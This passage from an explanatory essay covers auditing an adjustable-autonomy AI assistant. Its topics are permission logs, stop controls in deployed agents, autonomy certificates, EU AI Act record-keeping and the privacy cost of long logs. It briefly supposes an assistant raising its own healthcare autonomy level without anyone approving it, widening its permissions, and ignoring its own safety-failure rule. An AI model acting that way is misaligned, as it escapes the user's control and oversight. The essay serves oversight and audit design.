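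The auditor should also check payments separately, because a random sample of 300 would probably miss a single fraudulent payment. Each action has only about a one in seven chance of being included.

The free trial and the salt substitute are classification errors, which the designer can fix. The tablets are more worrying because something raised Margaret's healthcare level. Her base setting of 0.7 and the modifier of -0.3 give 0.4, but the log shows 0.6. The auditor looks for the change and who made it. If the assistant "adjusts internally", as BlueMirror describes in *Mixed Agency*, no person made the change, and the increase fails the audit even if every order arrived on time.

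Permissions can also grow while the autonomy level stays the same. The auditor can compare the list of permitted actions at the beginning and end of a year. If it has grown from 40 entries to 58, each of the 18 additions needs its own confirmation from Margaret or someone with authority to act for her. "Don't ask again" counts as a confirmation, but only for the actions described on the button.

A level that has only risen may just mean that Margaret has come to trust the assistant, so it doesn't prove a fault. Eight rises in a row would have a 1-in-256 chance if rises and drops were equally likely, but growing trust makes rises more likely. Comparing the rises with the failures is more useful. If the log shows two wrong refills and no drop after either, the assistant isn't following BlueMirror's own rule for safety failures.

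The auditor should look for this pattern in the settings Margaret chose, not in the effective levels, because BlueMirror temporarily lowers the effective level on days when its software estimates that her thinking is impaired. Those reductions could make a steadily rising level look as if it moved in both directions. The record must still include them, or the auditor would compute 0.4 for a day when the assistant behaved as if at 0.2 and mistake the difference for an error. The record must also give emergency actions, which BlueMirror allows regardless of the settings, their own label and include the signal that triggered them.

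An assistant can pass all six steps and still serve Margaret badly. For example, an irrelevant health alert that frightens her may be within every limit she set. As Adusumilli concedes, an audit trail can't prove that what happened was right.

### What 30 deployed agents record

Few existing products would give an auditor this much information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It rated their autonomy by the five user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from operator (level 1) to observer (level 5).

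| Type of agent | Number | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while someone builds them, often 3 to 5 once they run |

Even a single product can span a wide range of autonomy levels. ChatGPT Agent runs from level 2 to level 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. A user may not realise which requests will lead it to act on a website. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but agents triggered by a data change can run without approval.

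Of the 30 agents, 20 had documented ways to pause or stop them. Four agents that act by themselves had no documented way: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let the customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, Margaret would have to halt her medication reminders to stop one payment.

Records were less complete. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning, and six summarized their reasoning without a detailed trace. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor usage or only warned them when they reached a limit. Even with a detailed trace, a reader can't tell whether an agent was allowed to take a step unless the settings are recorded next to it.

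Staufer and colleagues compiled the index from public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. A control may exist even if no document describes it, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments. Many of the products have also changed since. Still, a buyer who can't find out how to stop an agent has good reason not to give it access to a bank account.

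### Autonomy certificates

Margaret can't audit the software herself, and developers have an interest in passing their own audits. Feng and colleagues propose that an outsider issue autonomy certificates. Each would be a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read it before dealing with that agent.

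*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the model evaluator METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The autonomy case would set out what the agent must do to stay within the level, the evidence that it does so, and the conditions under which the argument holds. If the agent failed the issuer's private tests, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

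Even a small change, such as a new tool for editing a database or a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, could void the certificate, though renewal might be faster after minor updates.

The proposal fits an adjustable assistant awkwardly. Margaret's assistant works at one level for films and another for money, and she can change both at any time, so a single maximum level would describe it poorly. An issuer could more usefully certify that the software follows the user's settings, with a maximum level for each domain. Frequent model updates would also mean frequent renewals. Private tests can't show how the assistant behaves in her home, so an issuer should ask for samples of audited records from real use, with the users' consent.

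A certificate for a lower level can also reassure people too much. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent which needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. If most users approve everything, the certified level is a more accurate guide to the agent's design than to its risk.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the product after its sale and in operation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The starting dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* match those for the oversight duties in Article 14.

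Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The *EU AI Act Operator Obligations 2026 Compliance Guide* gives a similar six-month minimum for organisations that use the systems.

Article 12's list of purposes doesn't mention the user's autonomy setting. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that common logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from people not exercising oversight. This is a scholarly argument, not a regulator's ruling, but designers still have reason to log the settings, because a log of tool calls would record the $240 payment without showing who had allowed it.

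### The privacy cost

The log that lets an auditor reconstruct Margaret's decisions could also show other people how she lives. BlueMirror keeps entries for seven years. At 347 a day, that comes to nearly 890,000 entries, including every question she asked. BlueMirror bases this period on the six years required by a US health privacy rule, plus a margin, but describes that rule as covering policies and procedures. It doesn't explain why a record of each blood pressure check must be kept as long.

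If Margaret asks BlueMirror to delete her data, the company deletes her health data and preferences but keeps audit entries that it believes the law requires. BlueMirror argues that the obligations to delete data and to keep records apply to different things, but they overlap because an audit entry may contain a health finding. After her readings are deleted, for example, the log would still include a note that they were high that week.

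Courts can also demand the log. If a customer uses only BlueMirror's cloud service, a subpoena to the company would produce the full log with the customer's identity attached. Customers with a device at home keep more of the log there, but a court can demand that part too.

Some entries are sensitive because they may reveal Margaret's mental state. Adusumilli describes recording the context of each consent, so that one given at three in the morning during a health scare can be distinguished from one given on a calm afternoon, and a caregiver may review the pattern. An auditor needs to know on which days the software lowered Margaret's autonomy level, but a seven-year list of days when it flagged her as confused could also be used in a dispute over her will.

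The designer can reduce this problem by keeping two logs. The decision log would record settings, rules, approvals and results, and could be kept for years. In the example audit, it would have 26 entries a day (23 actions taken without asking and three requests) instead of several hundred. The detailed log, which includes her questions and sensor readings, could be deleted after a few months unless she or a regulator has opened a complaint or the law requires keeping it longer.

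When a decision depends on a sensitive document, the decision log can store a fingerprint of it, which is a code computed from the document and a secret random number. Because the chain covers only the fingerprint, Margaret can delete the document and the random number without breaking any signatures. If she keeps them, an auditor can use them to confirm that the pharmacy's bill was for $240.
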